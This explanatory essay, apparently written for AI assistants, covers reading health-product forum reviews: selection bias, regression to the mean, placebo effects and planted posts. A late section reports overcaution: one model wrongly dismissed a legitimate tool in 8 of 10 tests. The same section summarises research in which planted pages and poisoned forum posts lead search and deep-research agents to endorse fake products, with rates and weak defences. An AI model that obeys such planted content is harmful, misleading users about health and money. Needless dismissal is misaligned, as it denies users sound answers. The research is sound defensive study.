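The reviewers may also have differed from the trial participants. They may have been heavier to begin with, and so had more weight to lose, or more determined, since they chose to buy a diet book rather than being assigned one by a researcher. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (2026) describes the same problem with digital programmes for muscle and joint injuries, where the patients who sign up may recover better because they are more athletic. De Barra left out trials that combined the cholesterol products with major changes of diet, but some reviewers could have changed their diet while using the products. None of this explains the fertility result well, since those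 reviewers seemed less likely to conceive.

Some people may also post reviews that are kinder than their private opinions. *The Platform Matters* compared hotel guests' survey answers with their public reviews and found that TripAdvisor users who had given negative answers in the survey posted more positive ratings. De Barra and colleagues doubted that error or exaggeration could produce a three- to fourfold difference in weight loss, and argued against fake reviews as an explanation because the difference was similar in every period from 1996 to 2012.

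John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist who has long criticized medical research, told Science News that the trials of these products had probably inflated their effects. If so, the reviews overstated the effects by even more than the comparison suggests.

Whether the missing people kept quiet or gave up early matters little to a forum reader, because their results are missing either way. The other explanations matter more, because if the Orlistat reviewers really were heavier, their average could be accurate for people like them.

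### Measuring the posting ratio

The *posting ratio* is how many times more likely a user who improved is to post than a user who did not. Nobody can calculate it from posts alone, because it depends on how many people improved and stayed silent. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (Zhu, Yin and Zhang, 2025) examines a setting where the overall success rate is known. Researchers who submit papers to large AI conferences discuss the results on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and the conferences' overall acceptance rates are public.

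On average, the conferences accepted 30.4% of papers, but 56.9% of the papers whose authors reported a decision on Reddit had been accepted. That is 0.44 accepted papers for each rejected one at the conferences and 1.32 on Reddit. Dividing 1.32 by 0.44 gives a posting ratio of about 3.0. On Zhihu, where 62.6% of the reported papers had been accepted, the ratio was about 3.8. Zhu and colleagues also studied four other conferences, where the average acceptance rate was 21.2% overall and 63.0% among papers in the posts, giving a ratio of about 6.3. These figures are rough because they come from averages, and in one comparison the Reddit sample had a lower acceptance rate than the conference.

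The same calculation gives a posting ratio of about 1.8 for the first cycle of the fertility study and about 35 for losing 10 kg on the Atkins diet. Both figures assume that keenness to post explains the whole gap, which is probably untrue in the Atkins case. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that how extreme a platform's ratings were depended on how selective its customers were about what they reviewed. An assistant therefore cannot apply a posting ratio from Amazon to a wristband forum.

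Even with the right ratio, the sample would still be biased. The rejected authors who posted, whom Zhu and colleagues call "complainers", had papers that scored well for rejected work. At one conference, ICLR, their average score would have ranked between the 80th and 99th percentiles of all rejected papers, depending on the year and the site. When the researchers reweighted the posts to match the true acceptance rates, the reported scores were still too high. The 60 unfavourable wristband posts may likewise come from unusual wearers, such as people who felt better for a fortnight and were annoyed when the pain returned.

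Most enthusiast forums have no public record to check against. In *Observational characterization of self-reported SR-17018 exposure and outcomes*, Picard (2026) surveyed 55 people who had taken SR-17018, an experimental opioid, while trying to come off other opioids. No controlled trial has tested it in humans. Picard recruited mainly through Reddit communities and other groups where people already discussed the drug, and moderates the main one. Forty-eight respondents (87.3%) said they had stopped or cut down their use of other opioids, which is close to the wristband's 85%. Picard warns that people who quit because the drug did not work or made them ill were less likely to be in those communities. Picard also cannot say how many members saw the invitation and ignored it, and another 55 replies from the same forums would not solve either problem.

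### One percentage, two wristbands

Suppose the wristband does nothing, but 40% of buyers improve anyway because sore knees often get better on their own. That means 20,000 wearers improve and 30,000 do not. If 1.7% of those who improve and 0.2% of the others post their results, the forum gets 340 good reports and 60 bad ones. 85% of the reports are then positive, even though the wristband is useless and nobody has lied. The posting ratio, which compares the rate among those who improved with the rate among the others, is 1.7 ÷ 0.2, or 8.5.

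Now suppose the wristband works and raises the share who improve to 60%, so 30,000 wearers improve and 20,000 do not. The same 340 good reports then come from 1.13% of those who improved, and the same 60 other reports come from 0.3% of those who did not. The posting ratio is about 3.8, and the threads look the same as before.

The general rule is that the number of good reports divided by the number of others equals the posting ratio multiplied by the number of wearers who improved divided by the number who did not. With *r* for the posting ratio and *p* for the share of wearers who improved:

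340 ÷ 60 = *r* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The posts supply only the left-hand side, about 5.67. Many pairs of *r* and *p* fit it.

| If this share of wearers improved | Improved | Did not improve | Posting ratio that gives 340 good reports and 60 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the wristband makes knees worse) | 15,000 | 35,000 | 13.2 |
| 40% (it does nothing) | 20,000 | 30,000 | 8.5 |
| 60% (it helps) | 30,000 | 20,000 | 3.8 |
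| 85% (both groups post equally often) | 42,500 | 7,500 | 1.0 |

Reading 85% as the wristband's success rate assumes the last row, in which people are as willing to report failure as success. The measured ratios suggest that this assumption is poor, but they vary too much to show which of the other rows is right. The Zhihu posts gave a ratio of 3.8, and 8.5 is only somewhat higher than the 6.3 from the four other conferences. If an assistant can say only that the ratio is probably between 2 and 10, the share of wearers who improved could be anywhere from 36% to 74%, a range that includes both the useless wristband and the effective one.

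With 4,000 posts of the same kind and the same split, the assistant could be surer that about 85% of posts are favourable, but it would know no more about the people who had not posted.

If the bias affects rival products equally, reviews might still show which of two products is better. *Assessment of Web-Based Consumer Reviews as a Resource for Drug Performance* (Adusumalli, Lee and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence for this. It found 77 pairs of drugs for the same condition that had clearly different user ratings on the health site WebMD and had been compared in published research. In 48 pairs (62%), more than chance would predict, the higher-rated drug also did better in the published research. In the other 29 pairs it did not, and in five of those the drug that users preferred was addictive.

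The bias does not affect all products equally. De Barra found that it had inflated Benecol's reputation more than CholestOff's, though the statistical evidence for the difference was fairly weak. De Barra and colleagues had earlier proved that a worse treatment can end up with the better reputation even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose 100 people take a useless product. Thirty recover and post about it, while 70 stay very ill and say nothing, so every report describes a recovery. With a better product, the same 30 recover and the other 70 go from very ill to moderately ill. If some of those 70 now feel well enough to write "helped a bit", the better product gets the more lukewarm reviews. An answer can therefore briefly compare a wristband with a rival, but the reviews don't support a confident ranking.

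### Looking for the people who left

An assistant can start by looking for the number of people who bought the product, which the threads don't show. A seller may state how many units it has sold, and a crowdfunding page usually shows how many people backed the product. The number of forum members is a poor substitute, because some members never bought the product and most buyers may never have joined. Comparing the number of buyers with the number who posted shows roughly how many stayed silent, but not whether their results were good or bad.

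A survey of customers is better than a forum if it reaches those who gave up on the product, but many surveys don't. In October 2019 Steam, a large online store for PC games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play, so anyone who gave up after an hour never saw the request. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the change using 21.6 million reviews. Reviews written just after the three-hour mark became 4.25 times as numerous as those written just before it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at that mark grew by 6.6 percentage points. If the wristband's maker says that 90% of surveyed customers were satisfied, the assistant should find out whom the maker asked and when, because a survey of people who bought a second wristband would be nearly worthless.

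Follow-up threads have a similar weakness. When someone asks "Who is still wearing theirs after six months?", the replies come mostly from people who are. Looking up what each member who posted early praise wrote later is more useful. An assistant that can search by username could do this for the wristband's 340 good reports, though many of those members will have posted nothing since.

Diaries are the best material in many forums, because the writer starts before knowing how the story ends. The assistant should count everyone who started one. Suppose 40 wearers start a diary in their first week. By week eight, 12 report improvement, 3 report none and 25 have stopped writing. The improvement rate is 80% among the 15 still writing, but that leaves out the 25 who stopped. Of all 40, 30% are known to have improved. The true figure could be as high as 92.5% if all 25 stopped because they had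 improved, so it would be wrong to count them as failures.

People who quit a product sometimes have their own forum. *Growing pains with kratom* (2024) compared r/kratom, a Reddit forum about the herbal extract that Reddit Answers once recommended for pain, with r/quittingkratom, a forum for people trying to stop. Signs of dependence and addiction appeared almost only in r/quittingkratom. According to the study, a newcomer who read r/kratom would probably think kratom was a mild stimulant or a mild opioid with more benefit than risk, while one who read r/quittingkratom would think it was a full opioid with more risk than benefit. An assistant that searches only for the product's name could easily miss the second forum, so it should also search for words like "quit", "stopped", "returned" and "waste of money". It should not average the two forums, because the members of each chose to join,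 and no one knows how many kratom users belong to neither.

*Best practices for the collection and analysis of patient experience data* (2026) notes that patients may have a symptom and never mention it, so a lack of complaints about side effects also proves little.

After these searches, the assistant will usually still not know what happened to most buyers. It should say so, with numbers where it has them: "Of 400 people who posted a result, 340 said their knees improved. The company says it has sold 50,000 wristbands, and I found nothing about how the other buyers got on." It should not offer a corrected success rate, because that would depend on a guessed posting ratio. It also should not suggest that the silent buyers were disappointed, since some may be happy with the wristband and unaware of the forum.

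## Allowing for improvement the product did not cause

Even if all 50,000 buyers replied and 30,000 said their knees had improved, the assistant would still not know how many would have improved without the wristband. Wearers can truthfully report getting better even if the wristband has no effect, and most of the reasons apply equally to people who buy nothing.

### Knees that get better anyway

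The *natural course* of a condition is how it develops without treatment. Most minor strains heal on their own, so a product that someone starts using three days after a strain will often seem to have worked by day thirty.

Osteoarthritis, the most common joint disease, tends to worsen slowly over the years, but the pain rises and falls. *Significant pain variability* followed 719 adults over 50 with knee pain for six years. At each check, between 23% and 32% reported that their worst pain in the past six months had been at least 5 out of 10 and at least two points above their average for that period. People whose pain varies this much can expect some much better weeks whether or not they use a product.

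The natural course can also hide a benefit, as it would for an ALS patient whose drug only slowed the decline.

An assistant should therefore look up how the condition usually develops and check how long each writer had been in pain. "I twisted my knee on Saturday and it's fine now" is almost no evidence that the wristband works.

### Buying at the worst moment

People usually order a wristband for knee pain during a bad spell, so the knee is likely to improve afterwards even if the wristband does nothing. This is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one.

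Suppose that people with sore knees rate their pain at 5 out of 10 on average, and that buyers order the wristband when theirs is at 8. Suppose also that the correlation between two ratings by the same person, some weeks apart, is 0.6. (At a correlation of 1, the first rating would predict the second perfectly. At 0, it would be no help at all.) If the average and spread of ratings among all these people stay the same, the expected later rating for the buyers is:

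5 + 0.6 × (8 − 5) = 6.8

The buyers started at 8, three points above the average, and only 60% of that gap lasts. Their pain falls by 1.2 points without treatment because a bad week had raised it above its usual level.

Individual buyers will end up above or below 6.8. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 points, about 77% of the buyers will later rate their pain below 8 and could truthfully post that it had gone down. About 31% will rate it 6 or lower.

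Englund and Turkiewicz (2021), in *Size of Regression to the Mean in First-Line Interventions for Osteoarthritis*, applied the same formula to two national exercise and education programmes for knee patients, one in Denmark and one in Sweden. They found a correlation of about 0.53 in data on American patients. They assumed that people joined the programmes with pain 0.4 to 1.3 points above the average for similar patients, so regression should have produced an improvement of 0.2 to 0.6 points. The programmes reported improvements of 1.3 and 1.0 points, so regression probably explained between 15% and 60% of the improvement. Neither programme had a control group that could have shown this.

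The same researchers later looked at people with enough pain to qualify for a typical trial of a knee treatment. These people improved by about 1 point out of 10 through regression, according to Lund University's *New study questions the efficacy of many osteoarthritis treatments*, while studies of knee treatments often find an average improvement of only 1 to 2.5 points. *Regression to the mean for physical function and quality of life* (Englund and Turkiewicz, 2024) found that people's ability to move about and their quality of life regress toward the mean too. A wearer who writes "I can climb the stairs again" may therefore be describing the end of a bad spell, just like one who reports less pain.

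The size of the effect depends on how unusual the starting pain was. Kamerman and Vollert (2022), in *Greater baseline pain inclusion criteria in clinical trials*, modelled trials of chronic pain and estimated effects from 0.13 to 0.78 points. The effect was larger when trials required more pain at entry and the ratings were less closely correlated. The 1.2 points in the example is higher because those buyers started so far above the average. An assistant cannot calculate a figure for real buyers without knowing their usual pain, but it can look for clues such as "Ordered this at 3 a.m. because I couldn't sleep", which suggests a large regression.

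### Other changes made at the same time

Someone worried enough about a knee to buy a wristband may also rest it, take painkillers, start exercises or buy softer shoes. *A systematic review and meta analysis of open label placebo effects* (Borg, Gedin and colleagues, 2025) includes a Portuguese trial on back pain in which more than 85% of the patients in each group were taking pain medication. In a randomized trial, the effects of these other treatments should roughly cancel out because both groups use them, but a forum has no comparison group.

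The assistant can at least count the posts that mention another change. If 90 of the 340 favourable posts also mention new exercises or a course of physiotherapy, the assistant should say so. It should not assume that the other 250 posters changed nothing else, since people writing about a wristband may not mention the painkillers they take.

### The placebo response and the placebo effect

Writers often confuse the *placebo response* with the *placebo effect*. The placebo response is all the improvement seen in people given a dummy treatment, including improvement from the condition's natural course, regression to the mean and whatever else they did. The placebo effect is only the part that receiving the dummy caused. One group given a dummy is enough to measure the response, but measuring the effect also requires a second group who get nothing.

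Robert Bratton and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Florida measured the response in a trial published in 2002. They tested the Q-Ray, an "ionized" metal bracelet whose seller later lost a court case over its advertising. According to *Are ionized wrist bracelets better than placebo for musculoskeletal pain?* (2003), they recruited 610 adults with pain in at least one of 12 places, from the neck to the feet. They randomly assigned each person to wear a Q-Ray or an identical-looking dummy for four weeks. The trial used *blinding*, meaning that the wearers, researchers and manufacturer didn't know who had which.

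HealthDay's *A 'Magic' Pain-Killing Bracelet That Isn't* (2002) reported that after 28 days, 77.4% of people wearing a Q-Ray bracelet and 76.7% of those wearing a dummy said they had less pain in the place that had hurt most. Average pain scores had fallen by between 1.3 and 2.6 points out of 10. The seller answered that "many thousands of people" had told it of their relief, and called their experiences powerful evidence. Those customers may all have been telling the truth, but the three-quarters of dummy wearers who improved could truthfully have given the same testimony.

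The researchers attributed the improvement to a placebo effect, which the 2003 summary calls "profound". The trial could not show this, because everyone in it wore a bracelet. Stephen Barrett, a critic of health fraud, told HealthDay that it needed a third group "to which nothing was done". Carter (2003), in *'Ionized' Wrist Bracelets for Musculoskeletal Pain*, noticed the same gap but still concluded that a bracelet will work for patients who believe in it. Of the 409 participants who said whether they expected relief, 80% did. That makes a placebo effect plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect was or whether there was one.

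Trials of magnetic bracelets have been less consistent. *Randomised controlled trial of magnetic bracelets for relieving pain in osteoarthritis*, with 194 patients, found less hip and knee pain with magnetic bracelets than with dummies. But patients could test their bracelets with a paper clip, so some may have known which kind they had. *Therapeutic effects of magnetic and copper bracelets in osteoarthritis*, in which 45 people tried several devices in turn, found them generally ineffective. One measure of pain favoured the magnetic strap, but the researchers had tested many measures without allowing for the chance that one would show a benefit by luck.

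Some trials include an untreated group. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) combined 37 trials in which about 2,900 patients received no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations, which let the researchers combine trials that used different scales.

| Condition | No treatment | Placebo | Active treatment |
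|---|---|---|---|
| All eight conditions | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Chronic pain | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Acute pain | 0.53 | 0.48 | 2.12 |

Across all the conditions, the placebo response was 0.44, but people who got no treatment also improved by 0.24. The placebo effect was the remaining 0.20, about a fifth of the improvement in patients who had the active treatment. There was no sign of a placebo effect for acute pain, though the estimates for single conditions are rough. Krogsbøll and colleagues also searched the *BMJ*'s website for "placebo effect" and found that 90% of the articles used the phrase for the whole response. An assistant that reads medical articles will often see this mistake and should not repeat it.

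### How large is the placebo effect?

The largest attempt to measure the placebo effect is *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, which Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche last updated in 2010 for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 202 trials that compared a placebo with no treatment, across 60 conditions.

For pain, the average effect was 0.28 standard deviations. If pain ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the worked example, that is a little over half a point out of 10, less than half the improvement that regression produced in that example. Outcomes reported by patients improved by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for those recorded by an observer. The authors concluded that placebos do not have important clinical effects in general, but can influence what patients report, especially for pain and nausea.

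The effects on pain varied widely around the average. The effect was 0.68 in four similar acupuncture trials by overlapping teams, but only 0.13 in three other pain trials. Effects tended to be larger when the placebo was physical, like sham acupuncture, than when it was a pill, so a bracelet might have a larger effect than the average.

Patients who get no treatment know it, so they may feel let down and rate their pain as worse, while patients on a placebo may exaggerate their improvement to be polite. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche therefore could not easily separate a real placebo effect on pain from biased reporting.

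Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013), in *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, reanalysed most of the same trials, and their estimates of placebo effects matched Cochrane's in all but one of 28 comparisons. They still disputed Cochrane's conclusion, arguing that an effect can only be called "important" in comparison with something else. In 115 trials that measured outcomes on a scale, they found no statistically significant difference between the benefit of placebo over no treatment and the benefit of treatment over placebo. If the first benefit is too small to matter, the benefit of many accepted treatments over placebo would be too small as well.

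That is a fair point about medicine, but it does little to support the case made by the wristband's fans. Failing to find a difference between two effects does not show that they are equal, and treatments did come out narrowly ahead on objective outcomes. More importantly, neither team's figures suggest that belief alone would give most wearers the kind of relief that enthusiasts describe.

Newer reviews mostly report placebo responses, so an assistant needs to read them carefully. *A meta-analysis of pain intensity changes after placebo interventions in facial pain* found that pain fell by about 30% in the placebo groups of 71 randomized trials, a figure that includes natural course and regression to the mean. Wen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Response to Oral Administration in Osteoarthritis Clinical Trials*, found across 130 trials that the response depended on how severe symptoms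 were at the start, as one would expect if regression played a part.

Bihlet, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of pain categories associated with change in pain*, tried to separate regression to the mean from other causes of improvement in 771 people who took a placebo for knee pain. The participants' pain on stairs fell by 36.8% over two years. The researchers crudely estimated that regression accounted for 26 percentage points of that drop, which leaves about 11 for the placebo effect and everything else.

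Laboratory experiments give larger effects. *Placebo effects on cutaneous pain and itch* pooled studies that caused brief pain on the skin, in which dummy creams had an average effect of 0.40 and sham electrical devices 0.67. That is some reason to think gadgets make good placebos, but a few seconds of pain in a laboratory may respond differently from years of knee pain.

### What people notice and remember

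A wearer can rate their knee as better even when it has not improved. Someone who has just paid for a wristband watches for good days, and may credit them to the wristband while blaming bad days on the weather.

People can also misremember their starting point as worse than it was. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross reported an experiment with a study-skills course that did not raise students' grades. Afterward, students who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. A wristband owner who writes "I was at an 8 and now I'm at a 5" may be making the same honest mistake, unless they wrote down the 8 before they began.

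The most thorough test of enthusiasts' own reports concerns microdosing, the regular use of psychedelic drugs in doses too small to cause a trip. In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) recruited people who already planned to microdose and had them hide from themselves whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. Participants put their usual dose into some opaque capsules and left others empty. They packed the capsules into eight weekly envelopes, each with a code that only the researchers could interpret, then shuffled the envelopes and drew four. Over the four weeks, a third of them got only placebos, a third got two microdoses a week, and the rest got two weeks of each. Of the 240 who started, 191 finished.

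After four weeks, the microdose group reported better well-being, more mindfulness, more satisfaction with life and less paranoia, much as forum users had promised. But the placebo group also reported more mindfulness and less paranoia, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. The estimates were imprecise, so a modest real benefit remains possible. Szigeti and colleagues attributed the improvements to the placebo effect, but everyone in the study took capsules, so regression to the mean and the natural course of symptoms could have contributed too.

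Their evidence about belief is stronger. Participants guessed each day whether they had taken a microdose and were right 72% of the time. Someone who knew how many capsules were empty but guessed at random would have been right about 62% of the time. On microdose days they rated their mood 4.6 points higher than on placebo days, when it averaged about 60. Once the researchers allowed for the guesses, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Energy and creativity followed the same pattern. When the researchers compared days with the same kind of capsule, people who thought they had taken a microdose gave significantly better ratings in 21 of 22 comparisons. Scores on computerized thinking tests did not depend on the guess or on the drug.

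People rated their mood before guessing whether they had taken the drug or a placebo, so some may have guessed the drug because they already felt good. In a later survey, 86% said they had been wondering which they had taken before anyone asked, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. A few people on placebo could not believe they had been taking it until they opened their leftover envelopes and found the unused drug. One of them remembered days that were "really, really focused and colours more vivid".

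The same thing happens with products that treat no illness. Many audio enthusiasts say that recordings with more data than a CD sound clearly better. In 2007 Brad Meyer and David Moran published a test in which recording engineers, students and audiophiles heard high-resolution recordings either directly or through equipment that reduced them to CD quality. Listeners who weren't told which version was playing identified it correctly in 276 of 554 trials, or 49.8%, about the rate expected from guessing.

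Critics replied that some of the discs may never have held any extra detail. Joshua Reiss (2016) later combined 18 experiments with more than 12,500 trials and found that listeners were right 52.3% of the time, rising to about 60% among those with training. So there may be a real difference, but a very faint one. Expectation and selective attention can explain why owners hear a dramatic improvement. Natural course and regression to the mean cannot, because hi-fi equipment does not recover on its own or vary from week to week as an illness does.

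### "If they feel better, it works"

Many forum members would answer that none of this matters, because a wristband that makes people feel better has done its job.

They have a point about pain. Pain is a feeling, so someone who hurts less because they expected to feel better does have less pain, and nobody should tell them that their relief is imaginary.

They could also cite trials of *open-label placebos*, in which researchers give people a dummy treatment and tell them it is one. Borg and colleagues found seven such trials, with 703 participants who had chronic back or knee pain. Compared with usual care or no treatment, the placebos reduced reported pain by 0.46 standard deviations and improved self-reported movement by 0.40. In one of the knee trials, with 60 people, taking capsules they knew were placebos for three weeks reduced pain more than no treatment did.

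This support is weaker than it looks. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own pain, often after hearing that placebos are powerful, so Borg and colleagues rated all the pain results as being at high risk of bias. The placebos made no difference in physical tests such as rising from a chair, and the one trial that followed people for three years found no lasting benefit. In the other knee trial, with 206 people, four injections of salt water did as well as eight weeks of exercise and education. The injections may have worked, or both groups may mostly have regressed to the mean, and the trial had no untreated group that could show which.

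The argument also depends on the wristband having caused the better feeling. A buyer whose bad spell ended on its own would have felt just as well without spending the money.

Even a real placebo effect does not justify the price. The Q-Ray cost about $100, according to HealthDay, and Bratton suggested that people might do just as well with a rubber band. Howick and colleagues mention that the perceived cost of a placebo can change its effect, so a seller might claim that the high price is part of the treatment, but would then need to show that the extra relief is worth the extra money.

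Feeling better can also be dangerous if the disease itself has not improved. In 2011 Michael Wechsler and colleagues gave asthma patients a real inhaler, a dummy inhaler, sham acupuncture or nothing, on different visits. The patients reported improvements of 50% with the real inhaler, 45% with the dummy and 46% with the sham acupuncture, compared with 21% with nothing. But their results on a breathing test improved by about 20% with the real inhaler and about 7% with each of the others, including no treatment. A patient who relied on the dummy would have felt almost as much relief as with the real inhaler, but their lungs would have opened no more than with no treatment. Similarly, a hot, swollen knee may be infected, and a wristband that makes it feel bearable for a few days could delay urgent treatment.

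*Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice* says that doctors who give placebos deceptively compromise their patients' autonomy. An assistant would do the same if it told a user that the wristband works, hoping the belief would help. Honesty may weaken the placebo effect, because Cochrane found larger effects in trials that had not told patients a placebo was possible. But the user asked in order to decide whether to spend money or seek other care, and a false answer would undermine that decision. If a user already owns the wristband, feels better and is not putting off treatment, the assistant has little reason to talk them out of wearing it, but it should still answer honestly if they ask why their knee improved.

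## Checking for planted posts and counting independent reports

So far, each of the 400 wristband posts has counted as one buyer's honest account of one knee. Some may be *planted posts*, which are written by or for a seller but presented as independent users' reports. Even if all the posts are honest, the 340 favourable ones are not 340 independent reports, because forum members see the same advertising, read each other's posts and vote on them.

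### How posts come to agree

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's story of a man who doubts a newspaper report and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. The second copy gives him no new evidence. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would give him a little more, but less than two reporters who had each gone to look.

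Suppose the wristband's sales page promises "better circulation in 14 days", and 50 posts mention better circulation after two weeks. Those posts are probably little better as evidence of improved circulation than extra copies of the sales page. The same 50 people are more like the two newspapers when they report whether their knees hurt less. Each person is describing their own knees, but all of them read the same promise before putting the wristband on.

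Members also teach each other what to notice. Someone who had never thought much about their sleep may read 20 posts about sleeping better with the wristband, start paying attention to their own sleep, and then write a similar post.

Votes make some opinions look more popular than they are. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news-sharing site a single upvote when they appeared. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. An assistant should not count 200 upvotes on a success story as 200 more successes, since a vote can mean "same here", "thanks for posting" or "good joke".

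### The peptide ban at r/Biohackers

r/Biohackers had roughly 830,000 members in late May 2026, when its moderators stopped them from starting new threads about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads. In a notice that 404 Media quotes, the moderators wrote that "companies are using us for AEO". The letters stand for answer engine optimization, which means trying to influence the answers that AI tools give.

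One moderator quoted by TechSpot said that spotting planted posts had largely become "pattern recognition". The moderators described accounts with ordinary-looking histories, and real people whom companies had paid to join in. The same moderator worried about punishing innocent members.

The moderators did not estimate how many posts were planted. But they read the forum every day and have tools for flagging suspicious accounts, and they still chose to restrict two whole subjects. An assistant that reads the threads once should not expect to reliably tell planted posts from real ones. It should also check the dates, because most of the forum's separate peptide threads will be from before the ban, when the moderators say companies were spamming the forum.

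Reddit removes many planted posts itself. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users saw 20% less of them than a year earlier. Reddit credited better tools rather than a rise in spam. These figures cover what Reddit caught, so they don't show how much it missed.

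An assistant can also cite a planted post before it is removed. A marketer told The Star that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day of their creation, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. An assistant should therefore check that a post is still up before relying on it. But a missing post wasn't necessarily planted, because some moderators also remove honest complaints.

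### What planted pages do to AI answers

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test of how often planted pages lead a model to endorse what they promote. An *endorsement* is an answer that recommends a product or treats it as effective, even with caveats. The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave them to 13 AI models that could search the web. Each model answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and six times with different kinds of planted material among them, for a total of 308 cases per model. The planted material appeared only in a simulated search engine, so nothing false went onto the real web.

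The models endorsed the planted product in 13.4% of attacked cases on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply only when the planted pages have already reached the top ten results, so they overstate the risk in an ordinary search. Companies have since released newer models.

In a further experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, the endorsement rate rose from 39% with one planted page to 55% with two distinct pages that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating a single page left the rate about the same. The repeated page was of a different type from the others, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the model seems to have handled plain copies correctly but mistaken several pages with one hidden author for independent confirmation. Planted forum posts under different usernames would also look like independent confirmation.

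Some answers moved toward the planted product without endorsing it. With the most effective kind of attack, this shift was noticeable in 15% of the attacks counted as failures. Models also can't easily catch the problem by rereading their own answers. When an attack on a technology question succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that didn't know about the attack rated them at 0.30.

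In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov put 176 questions to three open systems that run many searches and then write a long report. They found that sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. Differently worded questions on one topic often led to the same few pages, so one altered page could affect many answers.

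After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of supplement forums said that people were already trying such attacks. The researchers then collected 460 questions from forums such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides, mostly about compounds with little good evidence behind them, and simulated a planted mention of a compound that does not exist. The altered page turned up for 99 of the questions, and the final report named the fake compound for 46, or 10% of all the questions.

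That test used only one system, running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Current assistants may be more careful, and they differ in how much they rely on such pages. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user posts, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers could not test an attack on either without putting false material on the live web.

The choice of question also mattered. In the earlier set of 176, questions about weight-loss supplements almost never exposed the systems to an altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sites filled the results. Few such sites cover an obscure peptide, so forum posts about it have less competition. Unproven products may therefore be the easiest to promote this way.

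### Defences and what they cost

An assistant could avoid planted posts by ignoring forums. When Zhang and colleagues blocked sites with user posts, the average quality score of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But they warn that the score is not very sensitive to which sources a report uses, and that blocking also removes real community expertise. Ignoring forums also doesn't help a user who has asked what a forum's members think.

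Zhang and colleagues tried three automatic detectors that look for unnatural text, and all did badly. None reached 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was smoother than the genuine posts, so a filter that removed odd writing would mostly have removed genuine posts. Comparing finished reports didn't work either, because a report with a planted recommendation closely resembled the clean version. The researchers calculated the cost of having a language model screen every post, but did not test whether the screening would be accurate.

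Warning the model helps somewhat. When Chen, Ren and colleagues added instructions to examine sources, compare them with each other and watch for signs of manipulation, endorsements fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

A model can also be too suspicious. A *false rejection* is an answer that dismisses a sound product or report, and a test that counts only endorsements would miss it. In a smaller test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with no endorsements, about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program. Even with no planted pages present, in 8 of 10 cases it denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten of those questions sensibly, but when there were planted pages, it recommended a fake add-on every time. Claude didn't make this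 mistake with a few other tools, so the problem may have been specific to OpenClaw.

### Signs an assistant can check

People are poor at recognizing fake reviews by reading them. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 50 Amazon-style reviews, half real and half written by an AI model. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They caught 35.8% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 34.2% of the real reviews.

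Suppose that 34 of the wristband's 340 favourable posts are planted, and an assistant sorts them with the same error rates. It would correctly flag about 12 of the 34 planted posts and wrongly flag about 105 of the 306 honest ones. About 10% of the flagged posts would be planted, roughly the same share as among all 340.

Seven leading AI models from early 2025 did no better, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. They caught only about 9% of the fakes because they labeled nearly everything real. Newer models and specialized detectors may be more accurate, but detecting AI text is not quite the same as detecting planted posts, because a seller can pay people to write planted posts and an honest buyer may use AI to tidy up their English.

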